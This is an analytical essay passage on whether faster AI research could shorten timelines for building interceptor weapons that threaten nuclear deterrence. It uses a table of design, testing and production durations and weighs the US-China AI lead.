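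AI is also starting to contribute to research and engineering outside software. In June 2026 Pimpale cited OpenAI's discoveries in mathematics and physics, and noted that Anthropic had trained models in electrical engineering and demonstrated their 3D modelling. This progress is evidence against forecasts that assumed AI would advance slowly.

It is much weaker evidence about weapons, because an AI company can test a new program within hours, while testing an interceptor requires a rocket, a test range and a target. Suppose a weapon would normally take four years to design, three to test and three to produce in quantity.

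| What AI speeds up | Design | Testing | Production | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 years | 3 years | 3 years | 10 years |
| Design, tenfold | 0.4 | 3 | 3 | 6.4 years |
| Design tenfold, testing and production twofold | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.4 years |

Only the last case falls within Pimpale's two to five years. A state could meet that timeline by building more test ranges and factories in advance, or by producing weapons before it had finished testing them. The first option is expensive and visible, and the second risks deploying many interceptors that share a fault.

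The size of the lead in AI matters as much as the speed of research. Pimpale puts the current American lead over China at about seven months. If that gap stayed the same, China would take seven months to match the AI that an American programme started with. The programme would last two to five years, so at least 70% of it would remain when China caught up to that level. China could then use that AI to design its own countermeasures.

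Pimpale expects a country with better AI to use it to improve its AI faster, so its lead could widen. Even a lead that stayed the same length in months would matter more if progress accelerated, since at double the speed seven months would bring as much improvement as 14 months did before. But Winter-Levy and Lalwani's argument would still hold if the lagging state, without matching every improvement, could keep a few submarines hidden until the leader's advantage shrank.
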